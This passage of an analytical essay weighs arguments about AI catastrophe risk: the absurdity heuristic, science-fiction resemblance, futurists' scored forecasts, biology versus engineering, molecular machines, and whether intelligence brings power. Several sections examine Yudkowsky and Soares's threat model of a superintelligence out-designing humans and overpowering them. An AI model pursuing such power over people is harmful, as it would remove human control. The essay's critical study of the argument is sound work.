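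Alexander admits he has no good answer for someone thinking alone, who has to decide when to stop with no opponent to object. He suggests making predictions and checking how often they come true. If things you gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too quickly. He also suggests asking why a claim came to your attention. He thinks Neom deserves a second look only because a government says it will spend $500 billion on it, and he explains that away by calling the king a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict.

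Critics explain claims about AI in a similar way. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) attributes speculative thinking about AI partly to vague theoretical assumptions and partly to the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around the technology. This may well be true of some people, but Turing and Good had no AI company to promote. Alexander himself dislikes this kind of argument, because explaining why people believe something doesn't show whether they are wrong.

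### Resembling a film

People use "it sounds like science fiction" to mean "it sounds absurd", but they may also suspect that others believe the claim because they have seen it in films. This is a separate objection, because the absurdity heuristic means rejecting a claim for being unlike anything familiar, and films have made this claim familiar.

Nathan J. Robinson, editor in chief of Current Affairs magazine, is one critic who objects on these grounds. According to a hostile blog post, *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk Is That It Sounds Like Science Fiction*, he dismisses the danger as a "hypothetical computer monster". The post replies that you could dismiss nuclear war or five degrees of global warming in the same way, and that a program like ChatGPT would have sounded like science fiction when the author's parents were children.

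Robinson could answer that nuclear weapons exist and that climate scientists have measurements. The post claims there is also evidence about AI, and cites surveys of researchers, rapid recent progress, and the lack of any known way to give a much smarter machine the goals we want. A sceptic can dispute all of that, but would then be arguing about the evidence, and the resemblance to a film would no longer matter.

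(Robinson has broader objections to the people who give these warnings. For Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), he interviewed Émile P. Torres, who had defended taking superintelligence seriously in 2017 and later became a prominent critic of the movements in which much of the worry about AI grew up. Someone can reject a movement's values and still think that it is right about a danger.)

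In the New Zealand magazine The Listener, a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that science fiction has been giving the same warning for more than a hundred years. The reviewer means that the book isn't original, but the remark also weakens the objection that warnings about AI sound like films. After a century of stories about machines turning on their makers, almost any way that AI could go wrong resembles one of those stories, so the resemblance can't help anyone tell true warnings from false ones.

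Sounding like science fiction would matter more if someone had taken the details of a forecast from fiction. Writers choose events because they are exciting, and each extra event makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book isn't well developed, and connects the book with the Harry Potter fan fiction Yudkowsky once wrote. His fiction writing is a fair reason to look hard at any story in the book, but the argument's premises could still be true.

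Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that people who discuss advanced AI often write in an excessively "sci-fi" tone, full of uploaded minds, space exploration and cyberpunk, and that this makes listeners take their claims less seriously. He objects that the tone brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, and that the result reads like a fantasy for a small subculture. He doesn't claim that the technologies are impossible or even unlikely.

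In the same essay, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is at least as bold as much science fiction, but it sounds less like science fiction because he talks about clinical trials and the "marginal returns to intelligence" (how much being smarter helps with a task) instead of starships. So how much a claim sounds like science fiction depends partly on who is telling it, which is another reason not to put much weight on the sound. Amodei doesn't follow his own advice in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which introduces the dangers of AI with a scene from a story about first contact with aliens.

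### Why a future can feel unreal

Some people accept the arguments and still can't take the conclusion seriously. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this in an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. When he first heard of the danger, at a picnic ten years earlier, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Bostrom's book and found the case strong enough to take seriously, but it didn't feel real. He once asked a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, how to picture an AI killing everyone, and the colleague, looking pale, said "whirling knives". Nuclear war made Carlsmith think of burning cities, but AI made him think of "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining.

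Carlsmith used to take the lack of feeling as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because feelings are an unreliable guide to things people know only in the abstract. Young men who knew the trenches would be horrible were still shocked by them, and people who know they will die can still be surprised by a terminal diagnosis. Katja Grace of AI Impacts told him that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. A risk can seem abstract to the people thinking about it and still become concrete, as the war did.

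He noticed the same thing in himself with AI. A friend told him that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations, and he nodded. Some months later, researchers published a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt his intuitions shift. He had already expected something like it, so the paper shouldn't have moved him much.

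Carlsmith chose examples in which the feeling was wrong. In plenty of other cases, a person who can't refute a salesman or a cult leader still feels uneasy and is right to walk away. He knows this, and says readers should be more wary than usual of anyone who questions their gut feelings, himself included. His examples show that a true claim about the future can feel unreal, but false claims can too, so the feeling is weak evidence about whether a claim is true.

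The feeling may also arise because people distance themselves from beliefs that are unpleasant to live with, whatever the evidence for them. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, describes how its writer came to believe emotionally in both the dangers of AI and their own death, which had personal costs as well as benefits.

Carlsmith also offers a way to check whether you are dismissing something too easily. If your beliefs are consistent, your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later. Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, but think there is a 60% chance that better AI will push your estimate to 2% or more. The average of your future estimates is then at least 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%, so 1% is too low. You should never think it more than 50% likely that your estimate will double, or more than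 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who dismisses the danger today should therefore be very confident that they will never come to worry about it.

Your estimate can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive and, if it does, a 5% chance of catastrophe. Your total is 4%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 5% when AGI arrives. That rise is predictable but small. The median answer in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5% to 10% in about a year. Different respondents may explain part of the change, but it looks like the pattern Carlsmith was worried about.

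### Famous mistakes in both directions

In the early 1900s the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and by 1905 they could fly for more than half an hour. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, and a reactor was running in Chicago nine years later.

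The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two forms of this mistake in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), part of which *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints. In a "failure of nerve", forecasters have the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. Newcomb is an example, because people already had, or nearly had, the wings and engines they needed. In a "failure of imagination", forecasters don't allow for crucial facts that are still undiscovered. Rutherford's mistake fits this description. He was one of the world's best judges of the facts known in 1933, but nobody discovered the splitting of uranium until 1938.

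Clarke's first law, as *Technological Predictions* (2024) gives it, is that distinguished but elderly scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible and very probably wrong when they call it impossible. The law fits Rutherford, who was 62. But scientists have also called perpetual motion machines impossible thousands of times and been right every time. Even if the law were reliable, it would only show what is possible, and a possible machine may take centuries to build. Undiscovered facts can also hinder an inventor instead of helping.

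Arthur C. Clarke's third law holds that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. If this is right, an accurate description of technology far beyond ours should sound absurd, so people who expect a superintelligence to invent such technology can say that the absurdity is what they would predict. But the law doesn't imply that whatever sounds like magic is advanced technology, and most things that sound like magic are fiction.

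Many bold forecasts have failed. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. In 1960 Clarke imagined that huge factories running on cheap fusion power might be extracting metals from the sea before the century ended. No fusion plant sells electricity yet. Fusion is possible, since the Sun runs on it, but physicists underestimated how hard it would be to turn it into a practical source of power. Flying cars don't break any law of physics either, and a few prototypes fly, but hardly anyone owns one.

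Yudkowsky made a mistake of this kind in 1999, when he was about 20 and expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions this alongside Malthus's prediction of overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. He adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial predictor of doom and still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the argument. The failed prediction is still a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it tells us less about whether the AI he warns about is possible.

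### Scored forecasts

Famous mistakes are not a representative sample, whichever side collects them. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, without counting only those who became famous for being right. To find out, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, looked in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) at people who were famous for other reasons. He asked the research group Arb to score predictions by the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

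Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and ignored the fiction. It marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty on a five-point scale, from common knowledge to prescient claims with no trend to go on. The table gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the ambiguous ones. "Difficult" means a rating of four or five. The bottom row gives the totals.

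| Writer | All predictions (right / wrong) | Share right | Difficult predictions (right / wrong) | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 / 29 | 44% | 10 / 11 | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 | 47% | 14 / 10 | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 | 32% | 1 / 16 | 6% |
| All three | 171 / 218 | 44% | 25 / 37 | 40% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, but he expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people do business from Bali as easily as from London. In 1949, however, he expected robot explorers all over Mars by the early 1980s. Heinlein mostly overestimated space travel.

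These figures allow a rough test of the absurdity heuristic, because the difficulty rating measures how far a prediction departed from what people thought at the time. Difficult predictions came true almost as often as the rest, 40% of the time against 45%, which suggests that strangeness is only weak evidence against a prediction. They made up 15% of the successes and 17% of the failures. Using those figures in place of the 60% and 90% in the invented example, the 5% would fall only to about 4.3%. Who made the prediction mattered far more. Asimov and Clarke got 24 of their 45 difficult predictions right, and Heinlein got one of 17.

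This evidence is limited. There are only 62 difficult predictions, and scorers had to guess decades later how surprising each had been. Arb lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's satellite prediction after Karnofsky had drafted his article, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change. A prediction could also be rated difficult because it was unusually detailed, not because it sounded absurd. Writers whose predictions turned out wrong may also be less likely to stay famous.

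Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He admits there is no benchmark for a good record, since how impressive it is to get half right depends on how hard the predictions were. He thinks forecasts about AI deserve more trust, because people have put thousands of hours into them, while the science fiction writers were mostly guessing. But he argues that today's forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they were no better than Asimov's.

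The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion. He assessed forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Others were too vague to score. He also assessed people he remembered as good forecasters, though he warns that choosing them this way may have biased the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

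Caplan's score is the best evidence here for the absurdity heuristic, since someone who bets against bold claims will win most of the time. But a person could win 99 such bets and lose the one that mattered. A high score also doesn't show whether the forecaster would have recognised the rare bold claim that was true.

A futurist's success rate depends heavily on how strictly the predictions are marked, so the figure isn't very informative unless you know who did the marking. Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu checked the list that an admiring article cited for this figure and got 7%. Karnofsky describes two other projects that scored Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Those for 2009 were about evenly split between true or weakly true and false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

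Luu's explanation of why forecasters failed may be more useful than his percentages. The bad forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about each subject, and didn't study their past mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was accelerating growth. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that it wasn't speeding up. The better forecasters had deep knowledge of the field they were predicting.

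Luu calls the methods behind another futurist's predictions, those of Jacque Fresco, "indistinguishable from magic". Fresco assumed that computers and the scientific method would solve any problem he could think of. Luu's use of Clarke's third law as a criticism also applies to some arguments about AI. Someone who answers every practical difficulty by saying that a superintelligence would find a way is reasoning as Fresco did. To improve the argument, they would have to explain which difficulties more intelligence would remove, and why.

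### Forecasts about AI

For decades, most of the well-known mistakes about AI came from optimists. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, I. J. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training them because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

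Some recent forecasts have also been too early, but by much less than Simon's. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Ten months later, in January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* later gave a lower figure, saying that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both figures describe a single company that sells AI for programming, and the forecast was wrong for the world's programmers as a whole.

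In 2024 Amodei wrote that the AI he calls a "country of geniuses" could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. That forecast is compatible with the AI arriving this year, in 2040 or never, so Luu would call it too vague to score.

Other forecasts were too slow. In the surveys above, the date by which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, recorded their odds that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so this can't show that either estimate was unreasonable,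 but it favours Yudkowsky's by at least two to one. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology far too early, yet even he put the chance of this mathematics result well below 50%.

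## How far human technology has outdone living things

Track records show how often forecasters have been right, but they can't show whether a particular machine could exist. People who expect a superintelligence to invent extraordinary technology therefore often point to living things, which already contain extraordinary machines. Their argument has four steps:

1. Living things contain remarkable machines, so such machines are possible.
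2. Human engineers have surpassed many of them within a few centuries.
3. Engineers managed this because natural selection is a limited designer.
4. A designer much better than human engineers could therefore surpass human technology in turn.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument at length in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Calling natural selection a designer is a figure of speech. Some organisms leave more offspring than others, and their genes become more common without anyone choosing them.

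### The machines in a cell

Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "machinery" literally. In ATP synthase, a protein complex that helps cells make their fuel, a flow of protons spins a rotor much as a stream turns a water wheel. Many bacteria swim with a flagellum, a propeller with its own rotary motor. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, walks along fibres at up to 200 steps a second, keeping one foot attached while the other moves.

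The ribosome matters most to the argument. It reads genetic instructions and links amino acids in the order they specify, and the chain then folds into a protein. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria have nearly the same ribosomes but give them different instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the ribosome to a universal 3D printer, but it makes only proteins. Bone and wood exist because some proteins are enzymes, which help other chemicals react to form the hard material. "Universal" is therefore too strong unless it includes everything that proteins can help to make, and nobody knows how much that is.

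The algae mentioned earlier are the best example of a complete factory. Many strains double in number every ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two hours. At ten hours per doubling, a single cell could have more than 100,000 descendants after a week if nothing limited reproduction.

The British physicist Richard Jones has spent years arguing against Drexler's designs for molecular machines, but he agrees that biology gives "a proof in principle" that molecular-scale machines can manipulate matter with great precision. The think tank IEET quotes this passage from his book *Soft Machines*.

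That proof covers only the kinds of machine that already exist. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes bacteria as tiny machines that take apart the material around them and make copies of themselves, so that one becomes more than a million after 20 generations. Bacteria spread across the world billions of years ago, but they can't travel far unless something carries them, and they run out of raw material. Cells show that microscopic factories can copy themselves, but also that such factories can live all over a planet for billions of years without using it up. The claim that new ones could do much more depends on the other steps of the argument.

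Living things have been a good guide for engineers before. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books ever written contained about a million billion bits of information, and that at 100 atoms per bit they would fit into a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. He knew that 100 atoms per bit was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about 50.

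Yudkowsky and Soares compare Feynman's cube with a modern two-terabyte memory card, whose storage element is 0.6 millimetres wide and holds 1/57 as much information as the cube would. They suggest that he came within a factor of 1,000 of what engineers would achieve. But if the storage element is as thick as it is wide, it has about 100 times the volume of his cube, so the card packs information about 6,000 times less densely than he thought possible. The forecast was still impressive for 1959, but the gap means that engineers haven't caught up with DNA after more than sixty years of enormous spending on smaller electronics.

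### Aircraft and birds

Human technology has outdone living things at some tasks but not others. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, aircraft carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as birds can, at more than ten times the speed, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons. The tallest building is over 800 metres high, compared with about 116 metres for the tallest redwood.

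Engineers long ago outdid living things in the sense of doing one useful thing far better, but they haven't built a machine that does everything a living thing does. Besides flying, a bird finds its own food, heals its wounds and produces more birds, and no aircraft does any of these other things.

The result for a single task can also depend on how you measure it. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight. The largest cargo version of the Boeing 747 can carry nearly its own empty weight in fuel and freight. These ratios are similar, but comparing them is unfair to the aircraft because larger things are weaker for their weight. An animal twice as long as another, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, but its muscles and bones have only four times the cross-section. An ant the size of a horse therefore couldn't lift twenty times its weight, as a small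 ant can.

Machines and animals are more closely matched in energy efficiency. AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals with a range of aircraft, hoping that such cases would help to predict how AI will compare with biological minds. The table shows how many metres several of them can carry one kilogram using one joule of energy.

| Animal or aircraft | Metres per joule for each kilogram |
| --- | --- |
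| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a human-powered aircraft | 0.19–0.46 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086–0.16 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar aircraft | 111.7 |

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) didn't include the Zephyr in its original version, and found that the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best aircraft. In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr and reversed the conclusion, finding the best engineered design far more efficient than the best natural one.

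The Zephyr's efficiency score leaves out most of the energy the aircraft used. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres it flew in 26 days by the energy in a single charge of its batteries, about 10.4 kilowatt-hours. But the Zephyr recharges its batteries to fly at night, and Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* describes it as running exclusively on solar power. AI Impacts deliberately left out the sunlight, treating it like the air currents that help an albatross glide, but sunlight is the Zephyr's fuel. AI Impacts' method would make an aircraft that flew the same route with half the battery capacity look twice as efficient. For the 747, by contrast, Fernandez (2020) counted all the fuel, nearly 11 kilograms per kilometre.

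A rough correction lowers the Zephyr's score from 111.7 to about 2.1, in the middle of the albatross's range. It assumes that the aircraft emptied its batteries every night and used the same amount of solar energy again every day, for a total of 52 charges' worth. That assumption is a guess, so the real figure could be quite different. The albatross also gets help from the wind that AI Impacts didn't count, so I wouldn't trust either score enough to say which did better.

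Without the Zephyr, the result is mixed. The albatross beats every remaining aircraft, but several of them beat the butterfly. If you ignore weight, the butterfly easily goes farthest per unit of energy, because it weighs only about half a gram. AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence, since it covers few examples and neither engineering nor evolution optimizes for this measure alone. In the 2020 version, AI Impacts also took the fact that every entry fell within a factor of 100 as some evidence that trying harder wouldn't improve performance much. If that is right, even a superintelligence might be unable to build a vastly more efficient airliner.

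A larger set of comparisons would help, because anyone can pick transistors to favour engineers or self-repair to favour biology. AI Impacts began such a comparison, *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, but listed it as having no results yet.

### Why natural selection misses good designs

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers overtook biology because natural selection is slow, can only modify what already exists, and has trouble with changes that are useful only in combination.

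Even a very beneficial mutation spreads slowly through a population. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 3% more offspring than everyone else, which is a large advantage for one mutation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by about 3% per generation. In a population of N organisms, that ratio starts at about 1 to N and must reach about N to 1 before nearly all of them carry the mutation, so it has to grow by a factor of N². If s is the advantage (here 0.03) and ln is the natural logarithm, this takes about ln(N²)/s = 2 ln(N)/s generations.

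For a population of 100,000, the formula gives 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768 generations, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. For a population of a million, they mistakenly give 2,763 generations, which would be right for an advantage of 1% but not for the 3% they are discussing. The correct figure is 2 × 13.82 / 0.03, or about 921 generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 23,000 years, not 69,000. The correction doesn't weaken their argument much, since 23,000 years is still far longer than the afternoon an engineer might need to change a drawing.

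Most beneficial mutations never spread, because the first carrier may die young for unrelated reasons. The chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s, or 6% in this example, so the same mutation would have to arise about 17 times on average before it spread that far. Meanwhile, copying errors keep adding harmful genes, which natural selection removes only when their carriers die or have fewer offspring. One death can remove several harmful genes together, but a population can withstand only so many deaths, and minor defects persist.

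A famous example is the giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box but runs down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart, and goes back up. It is about fifteen feet long, and signals take ten to twenty times longer than necessary. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a direct path to the gills. As the giraffe's ancestors evolved longer necks, the nerve got longer too. Rerouting it would have taken several genetic changes at once, none of them useful without the others.

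Combinations of genes that help only when an organism has all of them are very unlikely to spread. If a combination needs five genes and 10% of the population carries each one, only one organism in 100,000 has all five (0.1⁵). Most of its offspring lose the combination when its genes mix with a mate's.

Eyes provide a fairer comparison than aircraft, because they do the same job in different animals. In humans and other vertebrates, the nerves lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave the eye through a hole, which causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes evolved separately, with the nerves behind the cells, and have no blind spot. Vertebrates would presumably be better off without a blind spot, but no series of small improvements has removed it.

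Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, in ATP synthase, the bacterial flagellum and the similar propeller of the archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so natural selection would have to produce both together. A rival explanation is that animals have little use for wheels without roads, and that blood vessels leading into a living wheel would get twisted. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that molecular wheels have no blood vessels and are obviously useful. This is a good reply, but it also shows that natural selection did produce wheels at the scale that matters for nanotechnology.

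Some differences between nature and engineering have nothing to do with bad design. A redwood only has to outgrow its neighbours, so it would gain little from being 800 metres tall. Apparent mess can also be useful. Jones's *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, a collection of posts from his blog Soft Machines, describes how cells vary their parts by editing genetic instructions after reading them. One kind of channel in squid nerves could come in 4.5 million billion slightly different versions. Nobody knows whether that variety does anything. But the human immune system relies on variety to recognise germs that no human has ever met, and it can mix and match parts to make about a trillion kinds of antibody.

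Natural selection has also had far more time to improve molecular machines than to improve giraffes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that designs often look rushed unless they are very ancient, as ribosomes and ATP synthase are. These machines also evolved in microbes, which reproduce quickly. A gene with a 3% advantage would spread through a population of a billion microbes in about 1,400 generations, or two months at one generation per hour. The giraffe's neck is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a ribosome. But extra time doesn't remove evolution's difficulty with changes that must happen together, so even very old molecular machines could have flaws that an engineer would fix.

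### Biology at the scale of molecules

Jones thinks biology is hard to beat at this scale. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he argues that cells suit the physics of very small things, which differs from the physics engineers are used to. The website Biostasis quotes his description of the opposing "engineers' view", that nature shows what is possible with "random design methods and a palette of unsuitable materials", so doing much better should be fairly easy.

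One difference is that water behaves like a much thicker fluid around a tiny object. Physicists describe this with the Reynolds number, which compares the effect of an object's momentum with the drag from the fluid's viscosity, or stickiness. It is the object's size times its speed times the fluid's density, divided by the fluid's viscosity. For a 100-metre submarine moving at ten metres a second, the Reynolds number is about a billion. For a bacterium a thousandth of a millimetre long, swimming thirty times its own length each second, it is about 0.00003. If the bacterium's motor stopped, it would coast for less than the width of an atom.

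Heat also keeps molecules in constant motion, and they bombard anything small from every side. The resulting jostling, called Brownian motion, would continually shake a molecular submarine and bend its internal parts. Surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale, so the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

Cells use these conditions. Random motion brings their parts together, and the attraction between matching surfaces holds them in place, so many structures assemble themselves. Proteins do mechanical work by changing shape. In Soft Machines, Jones adds that biological motors depend on the random motion, which would probably interfere badly with motors that have rigid parts.

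In Physics World he allows that evolution may not always find the best solution, but says he "would be very surprised if we can do better". He doesn't claim to have shown that better machines are impossible. He says that to answer the question, we would need to know how many times life began and how many alternatives failed, and nobody knows either number. He thought it unrealistic that anyone would, within 20 years, build an entirely synthetic form of life better adapted to Earth than existing life. That period has passed, and nobody has done it.

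*The hard limits of hard nanotech* replies to Jones that scanning microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision for decades, at room temperature and despite thermal jostling. The tip ends in a structure the size of a molecule, so heat doesn't rule out precise positioning. But the tip is attached to an instrument large enough to see, which helps hold it steady, and a free-floating machine would have no such support. The paper adds that conditions inside a cell seem so hostile to engineering that it is hard to believe biology works. Since it does, our intuitions about what can work at this scale may be unreliable.

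Transistors are a better counterexample. The gates of the most advanced ones are less than a hundred atoms across, and they switch far faster than anything in a brain, so engineers have already beaten biology with very small devices. In Soft Machines, Jones says chips don't reassure him, because a chip can work in a dirty office only if its makers seal it completely and send nothing but electrical signals in and out. A machine that works inside the body has to let some molecules in while keeping others out, and he hadn't seen a convincing design for that.

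Yudkowsky and Soares say that organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency, but they call the three molecular wheels "incredibly thermodynamically efficient". Both statements can be true, because a whole animal can waste energy even if some of its molecular motors don't. The second statement still supports Jones, because it concerns the smallest machines.

### The dispute over protein bonds

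Yudkowsky has another reason to think engineers could do better at this scale. He has argued for years that weak forces like static cling hold proteins together, whereas covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold diamond together. Breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole (a mole is a fixed, very large number of bonds). Breaking a hydrogen bond takes around ten, and overcoming van der Waals forces, faint attractions between nearby atoms, takes at most about four. Tiny machines held together by covalent bonds throughout could therefore be much tougher than cells.

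In some versions of his argument, Yudkowsky said that van der Waals forces hold proteins together "rather than" covalent bonds. Critics pointed out that this is false, because covalent bonds link the amino acids all along a protein's chain. The chain stays folded mostly because of weaker forces, especially hydrogen bonds and the tendency of its oily parts to cluster away from water. Some proteins also have covalent links between different parts of the folded chain. Collagen and keratin, which give tissues such as tendon and hair their strength, have covalently bonded strands running their whole length.

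Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to deny any of this. Materials break at their weakest points, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He wanted to give people who know no chemistry a physical reason why flesh is weaker than diamond. He admitted the explanation doesn't work for bone, which contains bonds about as strong as diamond's but has an irregular structure full of fault lines. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is more careful than his earlier remarks. It mentions the covalent backbone and says diamond is stronger than wood mainly because its strong bonds are denser and more regular.

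The critics were right about the wording, and Yudkowsky is right that diamond is harder than flesh. But his comparison with tape leaves out the number of weak bonds. In collagen or Kevlar, so many weak bonds hold each strand that a long enough strand will snap before it slides out, so a material can be very strong even when weak bonds hold its strands together.

It is also unclear how much a molecular machine would gain from being stronger. An enzyme holds molecules with weak bonds, helps them react, and lets go. A tool that held them with covalent bonds would have to break those bonds before it could release anything. Cells can also cut damaged proteins into amino acids and reuse them, which would be much harder with broken diamond. Rigidity doesn't rule out useful chemistry. Chemists use some small catalysts that have only covalent bonds, though these are generally less active than enzymes.

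Yudkowsky and Soares argue that weak bonds are common in biology because they make evolution easier. A mutation can slightly alter a loosely folded protein without breaking it, and may even improve it. Changing one part of a rigid, tightly bonded structure would less often produce anything useful. If this is the main reason for weak bonds, an engineer could replace them without losing anything. If molecular machines also need weak bonds to work, as many enzymes do, stronger materials would make them sturdier but interfere with their function. The answer may well differ between a cutting tool and a chemical factory.

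### From human engineers to a better designer

The examples don't establish the fourth step. Engineers beat natural selection partly because they can plan ahead, change several parts at once, and abandon a design that isn't working. A superintelligence could do these things too, but human engineers already can. So we can see from the giraffe's nerve why people could outdo evolution, but not how much an even better designer could outdo people.

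Human engineers have other limits. They have short careers, few of them understand several fields well, and they often patch old software because nobody has time to replace it. A faster mind that knew every field would help with all of these. It would help much less where physics sets the limit, as it may for the efficiency of aircraft, or where engineers are waiting for a test result. How far a superintelligence could get depends on which of these limits matters most for each technology, and comparisons with animals such as birds and giraffes don't show that.

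Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a thousand failed designs don't show that a machine is impossible, because one working design is enough to show that it is possible. But a machine can be possible and still be very hard to build, as with fusion power.

A modest version of the fourth step is easy to accept. Human technology is still improving, so today's machines can't be the best possible ones, and a much better designer would surely improve on many of them. The comparison with living things adds some support, because billions of years of evolution still left large improvements for a different kind of designer to find.

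For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger version, which is about machines that both copy themselves and far outperform cells. Algae copy themselves, and aircraft and transistors far outperform their living counterparts at particular tasks, but no machine people have designed from scratch does both. The analogy makes it reasonable to think such a machine is possible, but it also relies on the unproven assumption that a superintelligence would find out how to build one.

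## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power over the physical world

Living things show that remarkable machines are possible, but they don't show how many of them a mind better than ours could build. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said that superintelligent AI would be "something approaching absolute power".

Whether he is right depends partly on what "intelligence" means. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised he had basically defined intelligence as power. By that definition, more intelligence always brings more power, but only because the words mean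 the same thing.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this problem in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another supplement to their book. They use "superintelligence" for AI that vastly outstrips human intelligence, and assume that people, even in groups, can't compete with it in any practically important domain. They argue for this assumption elsewhere, but a reader who takes it as part of the definition has already agreed that humanity would lose. If intelligence just means skill at cognitive work such as science, engineering and planning, how much power it brings is an open question.

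### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while humans have built nuclear reactors and walked on the Moon. If a modest difference in brains led to such a large difference in technology, a mind much more intelligent than ours might have technology as far beyond ours as ours is beyond the chimpanzees'.

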